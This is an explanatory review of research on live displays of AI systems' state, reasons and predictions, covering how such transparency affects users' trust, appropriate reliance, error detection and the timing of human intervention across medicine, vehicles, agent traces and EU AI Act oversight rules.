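# Live visibility into AI decisions: effects on trust and early intervention

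## What live visibility means and how its effects are measured

A live display shows a person an AI system's state, reasons, predictions or actions while there is still time to act on that information. On a hospital ward, an early warning system shows staff each patient's estimated risk of deterioration and updates it as new test results come in. In the operating theatre, a monitor may show the chance that the patient's blood pressure will fall within the next few minutes. The dashboard of a partly automated car shows whether the car is steering itself. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, often shows a trace, which is a running record of its plan, reasoning and actions.

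People who design and buy live displays of AI decisions tend to hope that users who can see what a system is doing will trust it more and step in sooner when it goes wrong. These hopes partly conflict, because a person who trusts a system more has less reason to check it.

A display is live if it gives people information while an AI system is still deciding or acting. A bank's letter explaining why its software refused a loan may help the customer appeal, but it isn't live because the bank has already decided. An agent's trace is live if a programmer reads it while the agent is editing files and can still stop it, but by the next morning the same trace is only a log. Researchers mostly discuss this under the name of transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) quotes the US National Academies' definition of transparency as "a real-time understanding of the actions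 of the AI system". That definition includes understanding, whereas a live display only provides information, so whether people understand it has to be tested separately.

### What a display can show

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Chen, Procci and colleagues, sorts what a display can show into three levels. The levels are based on situation awareness, Mica Endsley's term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out their purpose from their position, and judges how likely an attack is. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to the machine itself, asking what it would have to show for its operator to perceive what it is doing,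 understand it and anticipate what it will do next.

Level 1 covers the system's goals, its current state and what it is doing or about to do. On a car's satnav, these appear as the line on the map and the next turn. Level 2 covers the system's reasons, including its constraints. For example, the satnav might show that the route leaves the motorway because of an accident ahead. Level 3 covers the projected outcome, with its likelihood and uncertainty, such as an arrival time somewhere between 17:30 and 18:00.

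Endsley's stages build on one another, but a display can skip levels. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A later restatement of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the levels as independent. In practice, a ward risk score is almost entirely a projection, sometimes with very little about why the score is high. An agent's trace shows plenty about its actions and reasons, but seldom much about how likely the plan is to fail.

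Uncertainty is not simple to display. Bhaskara describes one experimental interface that used red blocks to show a robot's predicted resource use. A solid block showed the use that was certain, and a semi-opaque block beside it showed that use might be higher. Another interface made the vehicle's icon transparent and added the text "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." Each addition gives the operator more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as a result.

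### Trust, confidence and reliance

Trust is a person's reported willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the system's output. The two can easily differ. For example, a nurse may doubt a risk score but follow it because the hospital's protocol requires her to.

Even where people are free to choose, questionnaire scores predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more readiness to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

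Confidence is a person's certainty that their own judgement is right, for example that an AI output is correct. In everyday speech, the word can also mean a good opinion of the system, but the two can go with opposite behaviour. In the experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants rated their own planning ability and the AI's. The experiment measured reliance by how closely their final answers resembled the AI's advice. Participants who were more confident in themselves relied on the advice less, while those who thought better of the AI relied on it more. A display that raised both might therefore have little effect on reliance.

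None of these three measures depends on whether the system was right. Appropriate reliance does, because it means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A widely used definition of appropriate reliance, from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. People often lack that ability, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note, and added explanations have rarely provided it.

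Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. When a display reveals that a system is unreliable, the display succeeds if its users trust the system less. A study that finds higher trust therefore shows a benefit only if it also shows that the system deserved that trust.

### A hundred cases

An example with invented numbers shows how a display can improve results while making people worse at catching errors. An AI system gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. A person accepts or rejects each piece of advice, first without a live display and then with one. Assume that the person's final answer is right only when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice.

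| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (of 20) | 18 | 19 |
| Accepts the advice (of 100) | 94 | 97 |
| Catches an error | 2 | 1 |
| Ends with the right decision | 78 | 79 |

Final accuracy is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected. It rises from 76 + 2 = 78 to 78 + 1 = 79, while the number of errors caught falls by half. The display changed the person's general willingness to agree. When an adviser is right four times in five, agreeing more often raises accuracy, and somebody who accepted everything without looking would score 80 and catch no errors.

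The display prevents two needless rejections but lets through one more error, so it does net harm whenever an accepted error is more than twice as harmful as a needless rejection. That could easily be the case in medicine or driving.

The assumption that rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision holds when there are only two options, but a doctor who rightly rejects an AI's diagnosis can still replace it with another wrong one. Chen and colleagues put that outcome in a separate category called "error".

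A similar pattern appears in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy alone would have hidden this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found that 16 used final accuracy, more than used any other measure. Counting acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately, as the table does, avoids this problem.

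Even that is incomplete, because a person may accept a right answer only because they had already thought of it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. One of their measures, relative self-reliance, is the share of cases in which the person kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Suppose the person in the example would have answered correctly alone in 8 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong, and that all the errors they caught were among those 8. Relative self-reliance is then 2 in 8 without the display and 1 in 8 with it. The companion measure, relative AI reliance, covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, so switching to the AI's answer would help.

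Measuring this way requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The design is clean but unlike work on a hospital ward, where nobody writes down their own estimate before looking at the score. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 studies. Results like these are evidence about how people judge one case at a time, and much weaker evidence about how busy professionals judge under time pressure.

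### From display to outcome

Chen and colleagues describe a short path from transparency to performance. Good information lets operators match their trust to the system's reliability, so they use the system when they should and override it otherwise, which improves performance. This path leaves out timing and what happens between a good decision and a good result. Both matter for live displays, so it helps to split the path into five steps.

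| Step | What has to happen | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person looks at the display and sees the change | Eye movements, time to first response |
| Understand | The person grasps what the system is doing or predicting | Questions put to the person during a simulation |
| Judge | The person decides whether the output is right and whether to step in | Acceptance of right and of wrong outputs |
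| Act | The person treats the patient, takes the wheel or stops the agent | Time from warning to action |
| Take effect | The action changes the course of events | Minutes of low blood pressure, crashes, deaths |

All five steps must succeed for live visibility to improve an outcome. If people completed each step 80 percent of the time, they would complete all five about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A new display that made everyone notice, but changed nothing else, would raise that to only 41 percent. A large improvement in an early step can therefore produce only a small improvement in outcomes, which a trial would need many patients to detect.

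The steps also take time. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, and an intervention can prevent the event only if

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to judge + time to act + time to take effect.

A monitor might warn an anaesthetist seven minutes before a patient's blood pressure drops too low. She takes one minute to notice the warning, half a minute to understand it, one minute to choose a drug and one minute to give it. The drug takes two minutes to work, so the whole response takes five and a half minutes and leaves a minute and a half to spare. If she is busy with the patient's airway and takes three minutes to notice, the response takes seven and a half minutes. The drug then works half a minute too late to prevent the drop, even though the prediction was just as good. The treatment is still worth giving because it shortens the drop.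 A louder alarm might save those two minutes, but it risks alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after many that needed no action.

Designers can make an AI agent wait for approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment, which extends the lead time for as long as the person needs. Anaesthetists cannot pause a patient's falling blood pressure in this way.

The chain depends on a warning appearing. Chen and colleagues use a distinction from research on alarms, between acting when an alert appears and taking no precautions when none does. The second habit is harder to see. An anaesthetist who relies on the predictions may check the pressure reading less often, and if the monitor then fails to predict a drop, she could notice it later than she would have without predictions.

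### What European law expects of the person watching

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns parts of this chain into legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The systems must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The article does not specify how many errors overseers should catch or how quickly. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. As of December 2026,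 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

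## Does seeing how a system decides raise trust in it?

People who can see more of how an AI system reaches its decisions tend to trust it somewhat more. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But results vary a lot between studies. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) cites several experiments in which transparency improved people's opinion of a system, and another in which it led them to question the system more and agree with it less.

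Most of the evidence comes from studies of finished decisions rather than live displays. Participants typically see a prediction, with or without an explanation, and then accept or reject it. The main exceptions are a set of experiments with mock travel and dating websites and an experiment with a simulated bread shop.

### Watching the work

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a mock travel site and asked 266 people to look up the same trip. Some got their results at once, and the others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a live list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found so far. Users could only watch the list.

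Everyone got the same flights. People who had watched the search rated the service 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for people who had seen only the progress bar, a difference of slightly under half a standard deviation. The rating combined questions about the service's quality, whether participants would use it, what they would pay and whether other people would approve of it. It measures perceived value, which overlaps with trust but leaves out the risk of depending on a system that might be wrong.

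Buell and Norton also had 118 people choose between a site that gave results instantly and one that made them wait for identical results. When the slow site showed its search, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a one-minute wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 percent preferred it after 30 seconds and 23 percent after a minute.

In a further experiment, Buell and Norton tested whether the display raised ratings simply by teaching people how much work a flight search involves. They gave some participants a list of about 100 sites before the search began, then showed them only the progress bar for 30 seconds. These participants believed that the service had searched 53 sites on average, while those who had watched the search guessed 28. Yet the people who had watched rated the service higher, at 5.13 compared with 4.49. Their other answers suggested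 that they did so because they thought the site had tried hard on their behalf and they felt grateful.

The amount of work the site actually did made little difference. In an experiment with 116 people, the site searched either 3 or 36 sources and returned the same best fare. The advantage of watching looked larger with 36 sources (5.16 against 4.47) than with 3 (4.65 against 4.44), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

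Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, later found a similar pattern with human staff. Customers who could see the process valued the service more and thought the employees were working harder. The evidence from chatbots is less clear. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) varied how long people waited for a language model's answers. Participants found answers that took 9 to 20 seconds more thoughtful than answers that took 2 seconds, but their trust was moderate and hardly varied. A delay is a much weaker sign of effort than a list of completed steps, so this does not rule out an effect of visible work. In the user study in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), all participants valued reviewing a model's reasoning before they saw its final answer, but people may like such a display without trusting the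 answer more.

### A disappointing result

Visible effort seems to help only when the result is acceptable. In their last experiment, Buell and Norton sent 280 people to a mock dating site that appeared to search 127 profiles and returned one match with a compatibility score of 96.4 percent. The match's photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. When it was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated the site 2.47, compared with 3.24 among people who got their match instantly. When it was attractive, the ratings were 4.06 and 3.34 respectively, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. People seem to conclude that a service is poor if it works hard and still returns a bad result.

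An explanation may soften this kind of disappointment. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 learners who graded one another's essays in an online course. Software then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Learners saw their final grade with no explanation, with a short account of the adjustment, or with that account plus the raw grades and the changes to them. Any explanation therefore came after the decision was made. Learners then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

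| What learners saw | Trust if the grade was over 2 points below their own estimate | Trust among other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and short explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With no explanation, disappointed learners trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others did. The short explanation removed that difference, but the extra detail brought it back. Kizilcec argues that people who get the result they expected have little reason to study an explanation, while people who are surprised look for a justification, which a fair procedure provides. The raw grades in the longer explanation may have turned their attention back to the unwelcome result, or may have confused them, since learners felt they understood the system better with the shorter explanation.

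Kizilcec concluded that designers should show "not too little and not too much", but 103 people in six groups, or about 17 per group, is a small sample for that conclusion. The gap also closed partly because learners who were not disappointed gave lower scores with the short explanation than without it. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) offers some later support, citing a 2025 study by Ngo and colleagues in which too much transparency overloaded people and made them sceptical.

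### Finding faults and missing them

Explanations can also lower trust by revealing a system's faults. Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner reported in 2020 that transparency lowered trust in a text-classification experiment, and Margondai and colleagues count this among several results that contradict the usual assumption that transparency raises trust. The drop would be harmful if the explanations merely made a sound classifier look arbitrary. A text classifier delivers a finished label, so its users have no process to watch.

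*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who saw the predictions of models whose workings were either visible or hidden. Participants who saw a model with few inputs and visible workings were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who could see a model's workings were also worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

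In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect of transparency depends on how often the AI is right. They asked 54 participants to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Another also saw the two features that had influenced it most, and a third saw those features plus the AI's estimate of the chance that it was right. Each participant worked through 20 cases with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, 20 at 75 percent and 20 at 90 percent, and learned after each case whether the AI had been right.

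When the AI was right 75 or 90 percent of the time, the added information made no significant difference to how often people agreed with it. When it was right 60 percent of the time, they agreed more often when they saw more. The increase came from cases in which the AI was right, and how often people accepted its errors did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that transparency can encourage justified reliance on a weak system without adding to over-reliance.

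The experiment was too small to establish this result. Each group had only about 18 people, and each person saw just eight wrong predictions from the weakest AI, so a moderate rise in accepted errors could easily have gone unnoticed. People also got no better at rejecting errors, although those who saw the most information spent longer on the errors they rejected. Participants rated their trust after every case, but the published analysis covers their behavior, so it is evidence about reliance more than trust.

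### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can both help people check an answer and make the system look more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then measured whether participants changed their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. Participants saw each recommendation only after it was finished and never learned whether it was correct.

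The original model was 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time in the experiment, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so following the AI made them slightly less accurate.

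The paper's statistical model provides a possible reason why explanations might add to this harm. Participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer were less likely to adopt its errors when their other attitudes were held constant (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also thought the AI more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the result, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more errors. The indirect associations through these two attitudes totaled +0.428, so participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer adopted its errors more often overall (a net coefficient of +0.173).

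However, the researchers randomised only the explanations. The rest of the chain consists of correlations among survey answers and behaviour, and a participant who liked the AI may have rated it highly on everything. Seeing an explanation correlated much more weakly with the outcomes, at 0.097 for trust in the AI's competence and 0.105 for adopting its errors. With 200 participants, either figure could easily be due to chance. The study offers a plausible account of how explanations could backfire, but little direct evidence that they did.

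Margondai and colleagues found another sign that explanations can shift responsibility towards the AI. They gave 557 students, mostly in business, a series of workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, each with a finished AI recommendation. Half saw a brief recommendation, and the others saw one with six to eight reasons. The students then rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome". Their average sense of autonomy was 3.84 out of 5 with the brief version and 3.73 with the detailed one. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was significant in only two of the six scenarios.

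The explanations reduced the students' sense of ownership, but their feelings about working with AI did not differ between the groups. The choices were hypothetical, and a student who will never meet the job candidate may feel little ownership anyway. A doctor who signs the prescription might react differently. Margondai and colleagues also report that students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity, felt slightly more autonomy with detailed reasons. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this result needs a separate test before anyone designs displays around personality.

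### Learning from outcomes

People can also judge a system by its results without understanding how it works. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared showing people a system's results with explaining how it works, in two online experiments with 800 and 711 participants. Participants estimated the chance that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first made estimates alone, then saw the AI's finished predictions and could revise their own.

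Some participants saw no explanation, some saw which factors influenced the AI most in general, and some saw which factors influenced it in that couple's case. After each case, half of each group also learned what the couple had decided. This feedback came too late to help with that case, but participants could use it in the next one.

Ahn and colleagues call their measure behavioural trust, but it is really a measure of reliance, because it records how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

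reliance = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction).

Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees an AI prediction of 80 percent and settles on 60 percent scores (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its prediction.

Feedback on outcomes raised reliance by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimated effects of explanations were all positive, but about half as large or smaller, and only one was statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues therefore report no robust gain from explanation. A small gain remains possible, since both kinds of explanation raised reliance in the combined data from the two experiments. Neither feedback nor explanation changed the accuracy of people's predictions much.

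In the bread-shop experiment, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024, *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*) analysed data from 609 people who decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, most participants made a first estimate, saw the AI's recommendation and chose between the two. One group also saw a live running total of the profit the AI would have made, next to their own. Other groups got an explanation of the AI's purpose, how it calculated its recommendations, or both.

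| What participants saw besides the recommendation | Trust at the end (1 to 7) | Rounds in which they followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 4.09 | 45.2% |
| Why the AI recommends what it does | 4.19 | 46.5% |
| How it calculates the order | 3.93 | 39.9% |
| Both explanations | 4.33 | 35.7% |
| Running profits, the AI's and their own | 4.84 | 48.2% |

People who saw the running total had the highest trust, 0.75 points above the group with general information only. Their use of the AI was only 3 percentage points higher than that group's, which could be chance. People who got both explanations followed the AI significantly less often than the group with general information only, yet their trust was no lower. This fits poorly with a general rule that too much information reduces trust.

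Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who could follow the calculation thought they could do it better themselves. But only 52 of the 609 participants made more profit than the AI. The explanation seems to have raised people's confidence in their own judgement more than their trust in the system.

The result for the running total is less certain because the researchers recruited that group in September 2022, four months after the others. The groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The comparison among the explanations does not have this problem.

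The experiment also shows how people can misjudge an AI by its results. In one version, demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves a day, and in the other between 50 and 950. With the more variable demand, participants followed the AI more often (48.3 percent of rounds versus 37.5 percent) but trusted it less (3.82 versus 4.82). Their use of it also fell by about one percentage point per round. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the AI by how close each order came to that day's sales. But it was designed to maximize profit over many days, and even the best order for that purpose will often look wrong once the day's sales are known.

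### When more trust is warranted

Higher trust is a benefit only when the system is trustworthy, so a useful display should raise trust more for good systems than for bad ones. Showing a system's effort does this poorly. Buell and Norton's travel site gained from showing its work whether it searched 3 sources or 36, with no reliable difference between the two. Their dating site lost favour when its work led to a poor match, but only because users could see the photograph and judge the match themselves. Someone who asks an AI system for a diagnosis or a long piece of software may not be able to tell a poor result from a good one.

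Explanations help if they are noticeably different when the system is wrong. In the car-price experiment, the AI was right only half the time, so any rise in trust would have been a mistake. The same problem arises when a language model explains a wrong answer convincingly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examines this problem in reasoning traces.

A record of outcomes is more closely tied to quality, since a bad system cannot keep up a good record for long. In both the speed-dating and bread-shop experiments, the AI did better than most people or better than people on average, so greater trust in it was reasonable. But people need many cases to learn much from a record. Suppose a user wants to know whether a system is right 60 or 75 percent of the time. She checks 20 independent cases and chooses 75 percent if the system gets at least 14 right, and 60 percent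 otherwise. She will mistake a 60 percent system for a 75 percent one 25 percent of the time, and make the opposite mistake 21 percent of the time. Rare failures are even harder to detect. A system that fails in 1 percent of cases has an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Early intervention makes it harder to judge whether a system's predictions are right. If a monitor predicts a fall in blood pressure and the anaesthetist treats the patient at once, the pressure may stay normal because the treatment worked or because the prediction was wrong. She cannot tell from that one case whether to trust the monitor more or less.

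## Do status displays help operators and drivers understand and take over sooner?

Pilots, plant operators and drivers increasingly supervise machines that do most of the work, and they have to take over when a machine fails or encounters something it cannot handle. Designers add status displays to keep them ready to do so. In experiments, displays that show more information often help people judge a machine's advice. There is less evidence that they help people take over a running system, and the results seem to depend on where the information appears and who decides when to transfer control.

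### Why people handle failures badly

Automation can take over four stages of a job: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through an infusion pump. Across 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation, more automation was associated with better performance while it worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but worse performance when it failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). Workload fell slightly as automation increased (−0.24), but so did situation awareness (−0.29).

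The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared software that only analyses a situation with software that also chooses what to do. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure is uncertain because only a few of the six experiments tested a breakdown. A plausible reason for the pattern is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose each action themselves, but not when they only approve or watch. All these correlations use the rank order of the conditions, so they give little indication of how large the losses were.

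The 18 experiments also differed in how clearly the display showed what the machine was doing, but this had no detectable effect on the trade-off. With so few experiments, a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the hope behind such displays as a possible "free lunch", in which people stay aware of what the machine is doing without giving up the benefits of automation.

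### One experiment, step by step

In many of the experiments, people manage uninhabited vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a typical one, in which 131 students with an average age of 20 each completed 200 missions. Each mission showed a map with a search area and two vehicles, which could be land, water or air vehicles. Participants had up to 25 seconds to choose the better one.

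Each vehicle had three numbers: its travel time, how easily others could discover it and its fuel use. Lower was better for all three. Percentages showed how much each number mattered in that mission. With weights of 80, 10 and 10, participants needed to look only at the most important number, but with 45, 45 and 10 they had to balance two. Symbols on the map marked conditions such as rain, which could raise or lower a vehicle's numbers if they were on its path.

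A program called the Recommender used the same information to propose one vehicle as Plan A. Participants could accept that plan or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. The researchers set the program to be right 75 percent of the time, so about 50 of its 200 recommendations were wrong.

Each participant did 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one. The sparse display showed how the program had rated the importance of the three numbers. The fuller display also showed which conditions the program had considered, how it had made its calculations and how it predicted the conditions would affect each plan. If rain lay across a vehicle's path, participants could check on the fuller display whether the program had allowed for it, but with the sparse display they had to work that out from the map.

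The researchers recorded how often participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and how long they took to decide. They used the two rates to distinguish participants' ability to judge the advice from a general tendency to agree with it. Participants also rated their workload, their trust and the system's usability. With the fuller display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more.

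About half of the participants also saw a label on each recommendation that described the program as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in it. The labels did not change overall accuracy. When the label was "somewhat", people took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, which suggests they had become more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports the same benefits of a fuller display in a similar task. It also tested prompting participants directly when their trust seemed inappropriate. The messages told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but did not make them any more accurate.

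### Catching wrong advice

More accurate decisions do not always mean that people catch more errors, but an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, is encouraging on this point. Participants directed uninhabited vehicles and chose between two plans, one of which the software recommended.

| What the display showed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
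| The plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons helped people judge both right and wrong advice. Showing uncertainty as well helped almost entirely with wrong advice, perhaps because it gave people specific grounds for doubt. If the software were right in 75 of 100 missions, the rates in the table would produce about 71 correct decisions for people who saw only the plan, 82 for those who also saw reasons, and 87 for those who saw reasons and uncertainty. Someone who accepted all the advice would get 75 right, more than people who saw only the plan.

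Later experiments are less encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two by Tatasciore and colleagues in which a fuller display made people more accurate, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice, but also more inclined to agree in general. In another, published by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people with the fuller display rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

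People's beliefs about the software may explain some of this. Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the advice would be before each block of missions. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low. When reliability was high, participants let more errors through, even with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people who expected good advice had not looked closely at the extra information. Any system that rarely fails has this problem, because its users have good reason to expect good advice.

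The content of the extra information matters too. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while software suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the display included a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave only the suggestion. Most of that benefit disappeared when the display also showed when the software had received the report. Participants then had to judge for themselves whether, for example, an hour-old report of fog was still accurate.

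### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 experiments from 1,714 search results. All were from fields where mistakes can endanger people, and more than half were military. The researchers grouped the experiments by what participants had to do.

| Participant's task | Experiments | Results with fuller displays |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the machine's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no extra workload; response times rose, fell or stayed the same |
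| Supervise the machine and step in | 5 | Often better awareness and performance with less workload, but with exceptions |
| Watch the machine | 6 | No clear pattern; few measured performance |

They concluded that fuller displays are promising for the first two kinds of task. Bhaskara, who had only five studies to review in 2017, was more cautious. Displaying reasons usually improved performance, but adding more to the display sometimes undid the gain. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews, including a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, that link fuller displays to more accurate use of advice without slower decisions or higher workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that fuller displays improve task performance on average.

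These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Rajabiyazdi asked about task performance, which is broader than how accurately people accept and reject advice. If a route planner's performance is measured by fuel use, for example, a display that helps her judge advice may not improve it. The displays also differed. The fullest version added uncertainty in Mercado's experiment and the age of a report in Wright's, so averaging the two results doesn't give the effect of either display.

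The methods also set different standards. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked at the direction of each result because some papers reported few or no statistics, which made it impossible to calculate an average effect. A meta-analysis estimates the average effect and its uncertainty. Suppose ten studies have an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. Most of the results would be positive, but the meta-analysis could not rule out an average effect of zero. Rajabiyazdi's result therefore leaves room for a moderate benefit, though designers can't assume one.

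Neither approach can correct for weaknesses in the studies. Twelve of van de Merwe's 17 studies used students or other people with no experience of the work, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

### Stepping into a running process

Noticing that a process has gone wrong and correcting it is a different task from accepting or rejecting a plan. The most realistic evidence on noticing and correcting problems comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe in detail.

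In the first two experiments, automation controlled individual components, and the displays showed its activity next to each one. Operators detected more disturbances, responded to them faster and reported that the task was less complex. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken and visual messages explained which equipment had failed and why. Messages that only described what the automation was doing did not improve awareness.

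In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold. Two extra screens showed its current step, its past and planned actions and any alerts. This time, operators with the screens detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks than operators without them. Awareness and workload did not differ between the groups. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both the agent and the plant, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

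That explanation is plausible, but the third experiment changed two things at once. The automation did far more than before, and the information about it moved to separate screens. Either change could have removed the benefit. A better layout would solve the problem if the separate screens caused it, but if operators cannot supervise an agent and a plant together, they would need less to supervise.

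There is also some evidence from uninhabited aircraft. In an experiment cited by Van de Merwe and colleagues, operators started evasive manoeuvres sooner when they had a fuller display.

### Knowing what the machine is doing

Faster responses may come from better situation awareness, but experiments have not established this. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, only one measured awareness. Researchers usually measure it by freezing the simulation and asking people what is happening in it.

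Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, used such questions to test displays for a robot vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. They divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw the robot move along a map, with icons for the state of its battery, mechanics, sensors and communications. The second group also saw zones that would help or endanger the robot, such as areas of possible shelling or difficult ground. The third group saw all of this, plus the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and how certain the zones were. Participants watched six scenarios and could not control the robot.

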